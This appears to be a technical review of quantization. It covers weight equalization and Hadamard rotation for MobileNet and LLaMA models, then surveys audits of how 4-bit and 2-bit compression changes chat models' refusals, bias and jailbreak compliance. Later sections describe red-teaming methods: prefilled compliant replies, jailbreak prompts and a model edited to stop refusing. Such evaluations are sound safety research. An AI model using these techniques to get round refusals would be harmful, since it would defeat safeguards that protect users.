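If the second unit is rescaled by 10 before quantization, its incoming weight is 0.40, which is exactly four steps, and its outgoing weight is 0.14. The largest outgoing weight is now 0.20, so the second layer's step size is 0.0286, and 0.14 rounds to five steps, or 0.143. The unit contributes 0.40 × 0.143 = 0.057 times x₂, about 2% too much. The last row of the table uses a general rule for choosing the factors, explained below.

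| Version of the network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output before rounding | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.04 | 0.20, 1.40 | 0.14x₁ + 0.056x₂ | 0.14x₁ |
| Second unit rescaled by 10 | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.14x₁ + 0.056x₂ | 0.14x₁ + 0.057x₂ |
| Both units equalized | 0.374, 0.237 | 0.374, 0.237 | 0.14x₁ + 0.056x₂ | 0.14x₁ + 0.046x₂ |

Magnitude pruning also affects these networks differently. Deleting the smaller weight in each layer of the original removes 0.04 and 0.20, which breaks both paths and makes the output zero. In the version rescaled by 10, the same rule removes 0.40 and 0.14, which both belong to the second unit, so the larger term remains.

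### Equalizing the weights of MobileNet

This happens in real networks such as MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, which Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) studied in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*. In some of its layers, the weights feeding one channel (the counterpart of a hidden unit) are so much larger than those feeding another that 8-bit quantization with a single step size can round the smaller ones to zero.

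Their method, cross-layer equalization, rescales each channel until its largest incoming and largest outgoing weights are equal. If these are r₁ and r₂, both become √(r₁ × r₂). For the second unit in the example, that is √(0.04 × 1.40) = 0.237. This keeps any channel from being much smaller than it needs to be, but a weight can still be far from the nearest quantization level, which is why the equalized version in the table loses 18% of the x₂ term.

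MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6, a ReLU that also cuts off everything above 6. Because this cutoff is fixed, rescaling a channel can change what the network computes. If a channel is scaled up by 10, an activation of 1 becomes 10, is cut to 6, and counts as 0.6 after the next layer scales it back down. Nagel and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU6 with an ordinary ReLU before equalizing. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing gets 0.1% right.

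| MobileNetV2 | Full precision (%) | 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72 | 0.12 |
| ReLU6 replaced by ReLU | 71.70 | 0.11 |
| Weights also equalized | 71.70 | 69.91 |
| Large biases also moved into the next layer | 71.57 | 70.92 |
| Original, with a separate step size for each channel | 71.72 | 70.65 |

The second and third rows give the clearest comparison because those two networks compute the same function. At 8 bits, one is useless and the other is within two points of its full-precision accuracy. The fourth row adds a step that changes the function slightly. Correcting the average error that rounding introduces raised accuracy to 71.19%. The full method also raised the accuracy of MobileNetV1, an older model, from 0.1% to 70.5%, compared with 70.8% at full precision. On ResNet-18, which tolerates plain 8-bit rounding, it added only half a point.

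In *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization*, Oh and colleagues (2020) objected that replacing ReLU6 with ordinary ReLU can reduce accuracy. In their versions of the two models, trained with different software, the replacement alone cut full-precision accuracy from 70.60% to 55.45% for MobileNetV1 and from 71.87% to 64.90% for MobileNetV2. They had to retrain both models before applying Nagel and colleagues' method, and the 8-bit copies then reached at most 67.52% and 69.12%. Oh and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which did better in their tests, but their objection is a good reason to doubt that equalization is an easy fix for every model. It doesn't affect the clean comparison, in which both networks already had ordinary ReLU.

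### Rotating the hidden state of a transformer

Most current language models don't use ReLUs, but their hidden state can be rotated without changing the function they compute. The numbers that describe a token can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the point. If the weights that write to the hidden state include a rotation, and the weights that read from it include the reverse rotation, the two cancel.

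Rotation helps because it spreads an outlier over many coordinates. If a hidden state has two values, 7.0 and 0.4, and a layer multiplies them by weights 0.1 and 1.5, the output is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Without rotation, rounding the hidden state to 4 bits gives a step size of 1.0, so 0.4 becomes zero and the output falls to 0.7.

A 45-degree rotation, combined here with a flip of one axis, replaces two values a and b with (a + b) ÷ √2 and (a − b) ÷ √2. The hidden state becomes 5.23 and 4.67, and the reading weights become 1.13 and −0.99. The output is still 5.23 × 1.13 − 4.67 × 0.99 = 1.3, apart from rounding in the figures shown. The step size is now 5.23 ÷ 7 = 0.75, so 4.67 rounds to 4.49 and the output is 1.48, which reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.18.

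Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied this to whole language models. The rescaling step before each block divides a token's numbers by their overall length, which rotation doesn't change. The step's learned scales would interfere with the rotation, so QuaRot first merges them into the neighboring weights. The nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block acts on each number separately, so a rotation can't pass through it. QuaRot therefore undoes the main rotation on entering each block and adds further rotations inside it, some of which the model has to compute as it runs.

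QuaRot rotates with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. These matrices are fast to compute and spread each value evenly over all coordinates. With weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all at 4 bits, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.10, compared with 5.47 at full precision. SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, which don't rotate, gave 83.12 and 14.26. Average accuracy on six tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6% with QuaRot. QuaRot helped less on Llama-3 70B, where perplexity rose from 2.86 to 6.66 and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

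Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, learned the rotations instead of drawing them at random. With the model's weights fixed, they trained only the rotations, for 100 steps on 800 text samples, to improve the model's predictions when its activations are rounded. The full-precision function therefore does not change. The table shows their results for LLaMA-2 7B with weights, activations and stored keys and values at 4 bits. Guessing would score about 35% on these tasks.

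| LLaMA-2 7B | Average accuracy on eight tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 66.9 | 5.5 |
| GPTQ without rotation | 36.8 | about 9,000 |
| Learned rotations merged into the weights | 56.0 | 9.2 |
| Further rotations computed as the model runs | 64.0 | 5.9 |

The second and third rows make the MobileNet comparison for language models. The two models have the same structure and compute the same function at full precision, differing only in their weights. The last row adds operations to the model, so part of its gain comes from the change in structure.

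### How much the choice of rotation matters

Liu and colleagues also applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B and rounded each version's weights and activations to 4 bits. Before rounding, all 100 versions compute the same function except for tiny differences due to 16-bit arithmetic, but after rounding the best version scored 13 points higher than the worst. Among random Hadamard rotations, the difference was as large as 6 points.

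Learned rotations reportedly beat random ones by up to 16.2 points, on Mistral-7B, but that figure is probably the result of a copying mistake. The two random-rotation scores used for it, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those listed for learned rotations without the extra operations. In the rest of the comparison, learning the rotations added between 0.9 and 3.3 points.

*DFRot*, from late 2024, traces the advantage of Hadamard matrices over other random rotations to the few tokens with massive activations. A Hadamard matrix turns one huge value into many values of equal size, which a single step size can represent almost exactly, whereas other random rotations produce values of many different sizes.

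More recent methods mostly learn better rotations or learn them faster. *ThinQuant* (2026) reports that its rotations gave a 4-bit Llama-3 70B a perplexity of 5.63, compared with 7.55 for DartQuant, which also learns rotations. *Activation Denoising* (Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the network's function stay the same. It changes each layer's weights so that the layer tolerates errors from earlier layers, and reports that this adds to the benefit of rotation.

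To find out why unrotated models fail, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits with one step size per token. Without rotation, 93 to 98% of the values in the inputs to the last matrix of each feed-forward block became zero, and those values held 19 to 31% of the input's total squared size. After a full rotation, about a fifth of the values became zero, and they held 0.5%. Rotation lowered perplexity from 142 to 8.4 in one model and from 35,162 to 11.2 in another.

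Even a small difference between rotations can change how much accuracy quantization removes. QuaRot's code can't build a Hadamard matrix for a layer width of 9,728, which Qwen3-4B uses. The usual workaround is to rotate 19 blocks of 512 values separately, which spreads each outlier only within its own block. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared this with a single rotation of the full width, which also leaves the full-precision function unchanged. Quantization lowered TriviaQA accuracy, originally 47.3%, by 11.2 points with the blocks and by 6.0 points with the full rotation, averaged over three random rotations. On two other models with the same problem, the full rotation helped less or had no measurable benefit, because the blocks had already removed most of the outliers.

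The damage that remains after rotation is still uneven. At the best 4-bit settings, four models each got 139 to 164 closed-book questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, and got 44 to 58 right that they had previously missed. Each model lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three had given. Of the correct answers that all four had given, three models lost 6 to 9% and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. The pattern held among questions on which the models had been about equally confident, so the margin alone is not enough to predict which facts a model will lose.

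### Why some methods can't tell equivalent networks apart

How well a network survives compression depends on both its weights and the compression method, so two networks that compute the same function can compress differently. The original MobileNetV2 weights, for example, fail when quantized with one step size per layer but work with one per channel. Testing the full-precision model's outputs on any number of inputs can't reveal this, so finding out requires examining the weights or running the compressed model.

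Researchers made these pairs with exact transformations, so the pairs don't show how often separate training runs produce networks that behave alike but differ in robustness to compression. The differences also shrink with more bits. QuaRot's 8-bit copy of Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 5.50, almost the same as the original's.

Some compression methods, such as the pruning method Wanda, are unaffected by rescaling. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. Rescaling a unit by s multiplies all its incoming weights by s, so their ranking doesn't change. It divides the outgoing weights by s, but the activations they multiply are s times larger, so their scores stay the same. Wanda therefore deletes the same connections in every rescaled version of a network, and the pruned networks still compute the same function as one another. An experiment that used only Wanda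 would find no difference between them.

Rounding can ignore rescaling too, if the weights are first put into a standard form. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, proved that each family of rescaled ReLU networks has exactly one member with the smallest total weight size, and gave a procedure that reaches it from any starting point. If a method always rounded that member, every network in the family would have the same compressed copy. (Plain rounding can also give one copy to two networks that behave differently, when their weights lie in the same rounding cells.)

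The proof requires every hidden unit to be connected to at least one input and one output. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output, and a single very large incoming weight would make rounding coarser for the whole layer.

A pruning method that is unaffected by rescaling can still be affected by other changes that preserve the function. Each weight in a rotated model is a mixture of many original weights, so Wanda would delete something different after a rotation, and the pruned original and pruned rotated model would no longer compute the same function.

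## How much safety behavior changes when chat models are quantized

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, such as requests for weapon-making instructions. A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Developers usually measure this rate on the full-precision model, but many people run a 4-bit copy that someone else made. Several teams have therefore tested compressed copies directly, and their results conflict.

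According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), an early audit, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), found that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Later audits have also found changes in both directions, but they disagree about how large and how common the harmful ones are.

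### The safest method depends on the model

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, argued that earlier tests were too easy for modern models. They took an existing collection of safety questions and had GPT-4o estimate ten times, for each question, how likely a model would be to refuse it. They dropped questions that averaged below 50 out of 100 and removed unclear ones by hand, which left 1,067. Five linguists then labeled the replies of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error (gibberish or repeated text).

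The linguists rated 90.6% of the original model's replies safe and 90.8% of those from a 4-bit copy made with QUIK, a method that leaves a few important weights unrounded. A 2-bit copy made with another method, QUIP#, gave 78.8% safe replies. Compared with the original, unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and errors from 0.7% to 6.3%, so nearly half of the drop in safe replies came from nonsense rather than harmful advice.

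Kharinaev and colleagues also used a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge the replies. Its ratings matched the linguists' 92% of the time. The table shows the share of replies it rated safe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4 bits, QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
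| 2 bits, QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

With 1,067 questions, differences of less than about three points could be chance, but several here are much larger. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits does not reliably predict safety either, since the 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama was safer than the 4-bit QUIP# copy. The audit later grew to 66 quantized variants, and Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that no method was consistently the safest among them either.

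The same study suggests that multiple-choice safety tests can miss unsafe behavior. One of the four Llama versions was a full-precision model that someone had edited to stop refusing. The linguists rated only 58.7% of its replies safe, but on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, it averaged 73.9%, the same as the original.

### Refusals that fell while quality held

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests. It audits 51 model-format pairs from six models with up to about seven billion weights, using GGUF at seven levels of precision and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference text. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, social bias and attempts to talk the model out of refusing.

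Kadadekar flagged a pair as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than two points while refusal fell by at least ten. Nine pairs met the rule, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality loss was just over the limit.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
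| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

These losses are too large to be the balanced flips seen on accuracy benchmarks. Every refusal change in the table is a multiple of 1/220, so each copy was probably tested on 220 harmful prompts. If rounding flipped a fifth of the replies, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of √44, or about 7 replies (3 points). A 12-point loss would then be very unlikely, even among the worst of 45 compressed copies.

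A quality check might not have missed all ten. The rule treats any rise in BERTScore as preserved quality, but a 4-bit copy of a small model is unlikely to write 8 points better than its original. Treating any change of more than two points, up or down, as a warning would have caught five of the ten. In the other five, refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points while BERTScore changed by no more than two.

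The size of the losses also depends on how one counts refusals. Kadadekar used both a search for set phrases and a judge model, gemma3:12b. The largest change the judge found in any GPTQ copy was 51.4 points, so the 68.2 in the table evidently comes from the phrase search. In Q3_K_S copies, the largest change it found was 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B copy in that format would not meet the rule by the judge's count. On one copy of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that all ten pairs were still flagged after this check, which is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figure. The large losses in AWQ and GPTQ copies of the smallest models are the most reliable part of the finding, because the first judge also found changes of more than 50 points in both formats.

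GGUF copies preserved refusals much better than AWQ and GPTQ copies of similar size. At Q4_K_M or higher precision, the judged refusal rate never changed by more than 2.7 points, although Kadadekar's full set of checks still rejected one Q4_K_M copy. The largest change in a GGUF copy was 16.4 points, at Q2_K. Rounding alone may not explain the difference between formats. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, so some of these conversions may have been poor.

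Kadadekar also compared quality and safety scores across the copies of each model. For each of the 36 combinations of a quality measure and a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Unrelated measures would produce much the same pattern, because the correlations in all six models would share a sign only about 3% of the time (2 × (½)⁶). The result is a good reason not to infer safety from quality, but it doesn't show that the two trade off against each other.

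Internal measurements were no better at identifying the dangerous copies. Kadadekar examined 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ models. Neither changes in a model's uncertainty about its first word nor changes in how well its confidence matched its accuracy distinguished flagged copies from the rest. The direction in the activations associated with refusal barely moved in any copy. Neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was not specific to the dangerous copies. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

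Changes in the wording of refusals were a better sign. Damaged copies began their refusals in more varied ways, and an index of four such changes flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies for further testing, including all ten in the table. However, Kadadekar chose the index's weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Computing the index also requires the copy's responses to harmful requests, which are enough to count refusals directly.

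The audit has no human labels, no conversations longer than one exchange and no prompts in languages other than English.

### Audits that found little change

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies from the 161 resulting configurations. The study measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply.

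The 4-bit copies had the same or a lower attack success rate than the originals in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more than quantization. At the highest temperature, the verdict on the same request became much less stable in vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and high temperature was mostly no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

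Prosvirnin and colleagues also found almost no change in what models wrote. They gave six models 313 forbidden requests at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, and had a separate model grade how harmful each reply was. The table leaves out two models with specially altered safety training.

| Model | Harmful replies, original → 8 bits → 4 bits (%) | Refusals, original → 8 bits → 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
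| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 → 0.3 → 2.2 | 95.8 → 95.8 → 96.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 → 20.1 → 18.8 | 38.3 → 35.1 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 3.8 → 4.8 | 70.6 → 72.5 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 → 7.3 → 5.4 | 75.4 → 76.0 → 78.9 |

One percentage point is about three requests, so most of these differences are probably due to chance. All four 4-bit copies refused slightly more often than their originals, and none gave more harmful replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that greater compliance is the main weakness of quantized models. Their conclusion rests on an internal measure of which words a model's activations favor just before it replies, and the replies don't support it.

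Searching for phrases can miss refusals. One of the omitted models was rewarded in training for explaining that a request was illegal and suggesting an alternative, and the search recorded a refusal rate of zero for it.

Other tests fall in between. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which attacked models with small random changes to the prompt, reports that rounding weights and activations to 8 bits preserved safety, while rounding weights to 4 bits tended to reduce it, by 10.5% in Llama 3. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that both quantization and pruning systematically weaken refusal in small models. But its pruning results vary greatly between models, and deleting up to 20% of Gemma-2-2B's weights reduced its safety by at most 2%.

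The audits used different models, formats, prompts and scoring, so their disagreement can't be traced to any one of these. For example, Kadadekar's largest losses came from Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2, which Prosvirnin and colleagues did not test.

### Passing refusal tests while writing stereotypes

Besides refusal, developers train chat models to avoid stereotypes about social groups. In the quantized models that Hua and colleagues tested, overall bias scores stayed steady, but bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some groups and fell by as much as 14.1% for others. These are the largest changes among many groups, so chance probably accounts for part of them. Answers flipped most often in multi-turn conversations. Fewer than 1% flipped on a multiple-choice set where models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty.

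*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on the same models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B in versions from 16 bits down to about 1 bit per weight. At every precision, Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in about 97% of the multiple-choice bias questions. The open-ended test didn't ask for stereotypes but gave the models room to bring them up. In an example from *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), a landlord's late-paying tenants include both students and middle-aged people, and a stereotyped reply would generalize about one of those groups.

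The table shows how often replies contained a stereotype on this test and on CEB, a separate set in which models continue a biased text. One judge, Qwen3-8B, is from the same family as the tested model, and the other is from a different company.

| Test and judge | "4-bit" copy (%) | "2-bit" copy (%) | 1-bit version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, same-family judge | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
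| Open-ended requests, independent judge | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| CEB, same-family judge | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| CEB, independent judge | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |

A model can clearly pass the refusal and multiple-choice tests and still put a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. It is less clear that quantization causes this. The independent judge's rates start at the 4-bit copy, so they don't show how often the original model stereotyped, and on the first test they hardly rise below 4 bits. The best evidence for an increase is the rise from 13.5% to 23.0% on CEB, with about 960 replies at each precision. The 1-bit version is weaker evidence because it is a separately built low-bit model. Ferrara also compared 8-bit and 2-bit copies in five model families, found no change larger than the margin of error, and calls the effect of compression on the open-ended rate provisional.

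Ferrara uses the same noise formula that predicts flips on benchmarks to explain why refusals might hold while other behavior shifts. Training directly teaches models to refuse obviously harmful requests, which should give those refusals wide margins. It does much less to teach them not to volunteer a stereotype in a long answer, so those margins should be narrow. With rounding noise of σ = 0.5, a refusal with a margin of 3 practically never flips, and if the noise doubles it flips 0.1% of the time. An answer that avoids a stereotype by a margin of 0.5 flips 16% of the time, and 31% if the noise doubles.

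Rounding also removes some stereotypes, so narrow margins alone don't guarantee more of them. Suppose 240 of 1,000 answers contain a stereotype. If rounding flips 10% of each group, 76 answers gain a stereotype and 24 lose one, and the total rises to 292. But if the stereotyped answers have narrower margins and 32% of them flip, about 76 answers change each way and the total stays about the same. Wrong answers on exam questions follow this second pattern, which may be why the independent judge's rates on the first test were flat.

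Ferrara did not measure the margins, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits Hua and colleagues' finding that near-certain answers hardly ever flip. Ferrara adds that methods such as AWQ select which weights to protect using sample text that contains no information about bias, so they do not specifically protect the weights that prevent it. Letting the model reason before it answered roughly halved the same-family judge's rate for Qwen3.6-27B, but left it almost unchanged for Gemma-4-31B.

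### Broken chat formats and broken replies

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers separating the user's turns from its own. Someone running the model on their own computer can write the first words of its reply, such as "Sure, here is", and let it continue. According to Kaya, *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tried this on GGUF copies and found that failures at 2 bits occurred mostly in the smallest models. Kaya notes that the same person could also remove the safety training from the weights directly. The test is therefore more useful for measuring how firmly a copy refuses than for estimating the danger from this attack.

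Severe damage can also make a copy look safer than it is. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested Gemma-7B on English prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The original model gave unsafe replies 6.9% of the time. A copy made with SmoothQuant gave none, but 99.8% of its replies were invalid. An audit that counted only unsafe replies would have ranked this copy as the safest. AWQ and GPTQ each changed the share of safe replies by less than one percentage point. An AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.6 points, less than the original's standard deviation of 3.3.

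### Few audits of larger models

Most of these audits used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and few included open models with more than 30 billion. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts, but they quantized the attention keys and values that a model stores while it runs, not its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no single bit width is safe for all models.

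Ferrara's second model, Gemma-4-31B, also has just over 30 billion weights. Its stereotype rate rose from 3.8% at 4 bits to 6.9% at 2 bits, but these figures come from the judge in Qwen's own model family, which gave much lower rates than the independent judges. There is little evidence on how rounding the weights of models this large affects their refusals.

### Where the audits agree

Copies at 8 bits rarely behave very differently from their originals, and the exceptions are conversions that break the model altogether. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF copies, and Prosvirnin and colleagues found similarly small changes. Hua and colleagues counted four to six times as many changed responses at 4 bits as at 8.

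At 4 bits and below, the change in safety behavior depends on the combination of model and quantization method. Even the more reassuring audits include a model whose safety got much worse, such as SmolLM3-3B, and even in Kadadekar's audit some formats left refusal nearly unchanged. The worst cases are often small models or models with weak safety training, but size alone doesn't predict them, since the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model in Prosvirnin and colleagues' audit hardly changed.

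General quality scores can't replace safety tests. In five of Kadadekar's quantized copies, refusal rates fell by at least 12 points while BERTScore changed by less than two. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with perplexity. Refusal tests can also miss bias in open-ended responses.

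## Is the safety change noise or the particular rounding error?

Refusal rose in some of the audited copies and fell in others. There are two possible explanations. Refusal may be so fragile that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding disturbs it, and whether it rises or falls depends on the model. Or the pattern of the rounding error may matter, so two errors of the same size could have opposite effects on the same model. In November 2026, Kaya tested these explanations by adding artificial errors to the weights, with the same size as the real rounding error but different patterns.

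### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared three chat models, each with three to four billion weights, with their compressed copies on the same prompts. In the "forced start" test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the "free start" test, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, decided whether each reply did what the request asked.

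An 8-bit copy of each model gave a baseline for how often the judge's label changes by chance. Running the original twice produced identical text, but only 7 to 35% of the 8-bit copies' forced-start replies matched the original word for word, and the label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. The labels changed in both directions, and the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points. Kaya therefore ignored individual label changes and measured the net shift in that share. The table shows this shift for the 4-bit copies, in percentage points.

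| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Two of these shifts are clearly larger than chance would explain. With a forced start, the judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The copy alone gave a harmful reply on 68 prompts, and the original alone did on 33. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%.

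The Llama copy also refused 15.2% of 210 harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, compared with 9.5% for the original, so it was not simply safer.

Kaya also labeled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which version had written them. These labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points. Part of the gap between Kaya's labels and the judge's comes from replies cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the judge tended to count it only if it contained the harmful content itself.

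The larger figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had found a difference, but these account for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs that represents the remaining 461 prompts. Each pair in half of that sample counts for 2.8 points, so about five pairs produce most of the extra shift. The labels are good evidence that the copy became more harmful, but not of how much more.

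### Artificial errors of the same size

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error. Kaya built full-precision models with different errors in place of E. The table shows each kind of error applied to the five weights from the earlier rounding example.

| Version | Error added | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.03, −0.12, 0.27, 0.49, 0.70 |
| Real rounding error | −0.03, +0.02, +0.03, +0.01, 0 | 0, −0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 |
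| Sign reversed | +0.03, −0.02, −0.03, −0.01, 0 | 0.06, −0.14, 0.24, 0.48, 0.70 |
| Shuffled | +0.01, −0.03, 0, +0.03, +0.02 | 0.04, −0.15, 0.27, 0.52, 0.72 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.02, −0.01, +0.01, −0.04, +0.01 | 0.05, −0.13, 0.28, 0.45, 0.71 |
| Halved | −0.015, +0.01, +0.015, +0.005, 0 | 0.015, −0.11, 0.285, 0.495, 0.70 |
| Doubled | −0.06, +0.04, +0.06, +0.02, 0 | −0.03, −0.08, 0.33, 0.51, 0.70 |

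The reversed, shuffled and Gaussian errors are the same size as the real rounding error, because the squared errors add up to 0.0023 in each case.

The expansion behind Tran and colleagues' bound shows what to expect from these controls. For a small error, the change in a model's tendency to comply is roughly

g·E + ½ EᵀHE

where g is the gradient of that tendency and H its curvature. The first term changes sign when E does, averages zero over random errors, and doubles when E doubles. The second term keeps its sign when E is reversed and doesn't average out. If refusal is fragile in the sense above, the second term dominates, and random and reversed errors should shift the model the same way as the real error. If the pattern matters, the first term dominates, the reversed error should shift the model the other way, and random errors should cancel out.

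| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The results mostly follow the first term. The shifts from random errors average close to zero, the reversed error shifts each model the opposite way, and the shift grows almost linearly with the size of the real error. Half the difference between the shifts from the real and reversed errors estimates the first term, at +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum estimates the second, at +1.6 and −3.3. So up to a third of Llama's shift may come from a general tendency to refuse more when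 its weights change.

A quality check can also give little warning of a change in safety. The halved error raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on harmless replies by only about 0.5%, but it lowered the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points.

### What the controls leave open

The random errors had an average effect on compliance near zero, but individual errors shifted it by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal in this model is therefore fragile in the sense that an arbitrary error of this size can move it by several points, in a direction that depends on the error.

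It is less certain that real rounding error is worse than random error. Six random errors per model are too few to settle this, because if the real error were just another draw, it would still be the most extreme of the seven one time in seven in each model. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two tests where the real copy had already shifted, which made finding an extreme real error more likely. The straight-line growth shows that the shifts are real effects of this particular error, but random errors might behave the same way, and Kaya didn't scale them.

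In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled errors lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average and the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5. Shuffling keeps the values of the rounding errors and changes only which weights they are added to. The values themselves may therefore push this model toward refusal, regardless of their position.

Other 4-bit methods gave mixed results. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0), and the GGUF format Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. MXFP4, a format that stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers, lowered it by 16.0 points but left Qwen2.5-3B almost unchanged.

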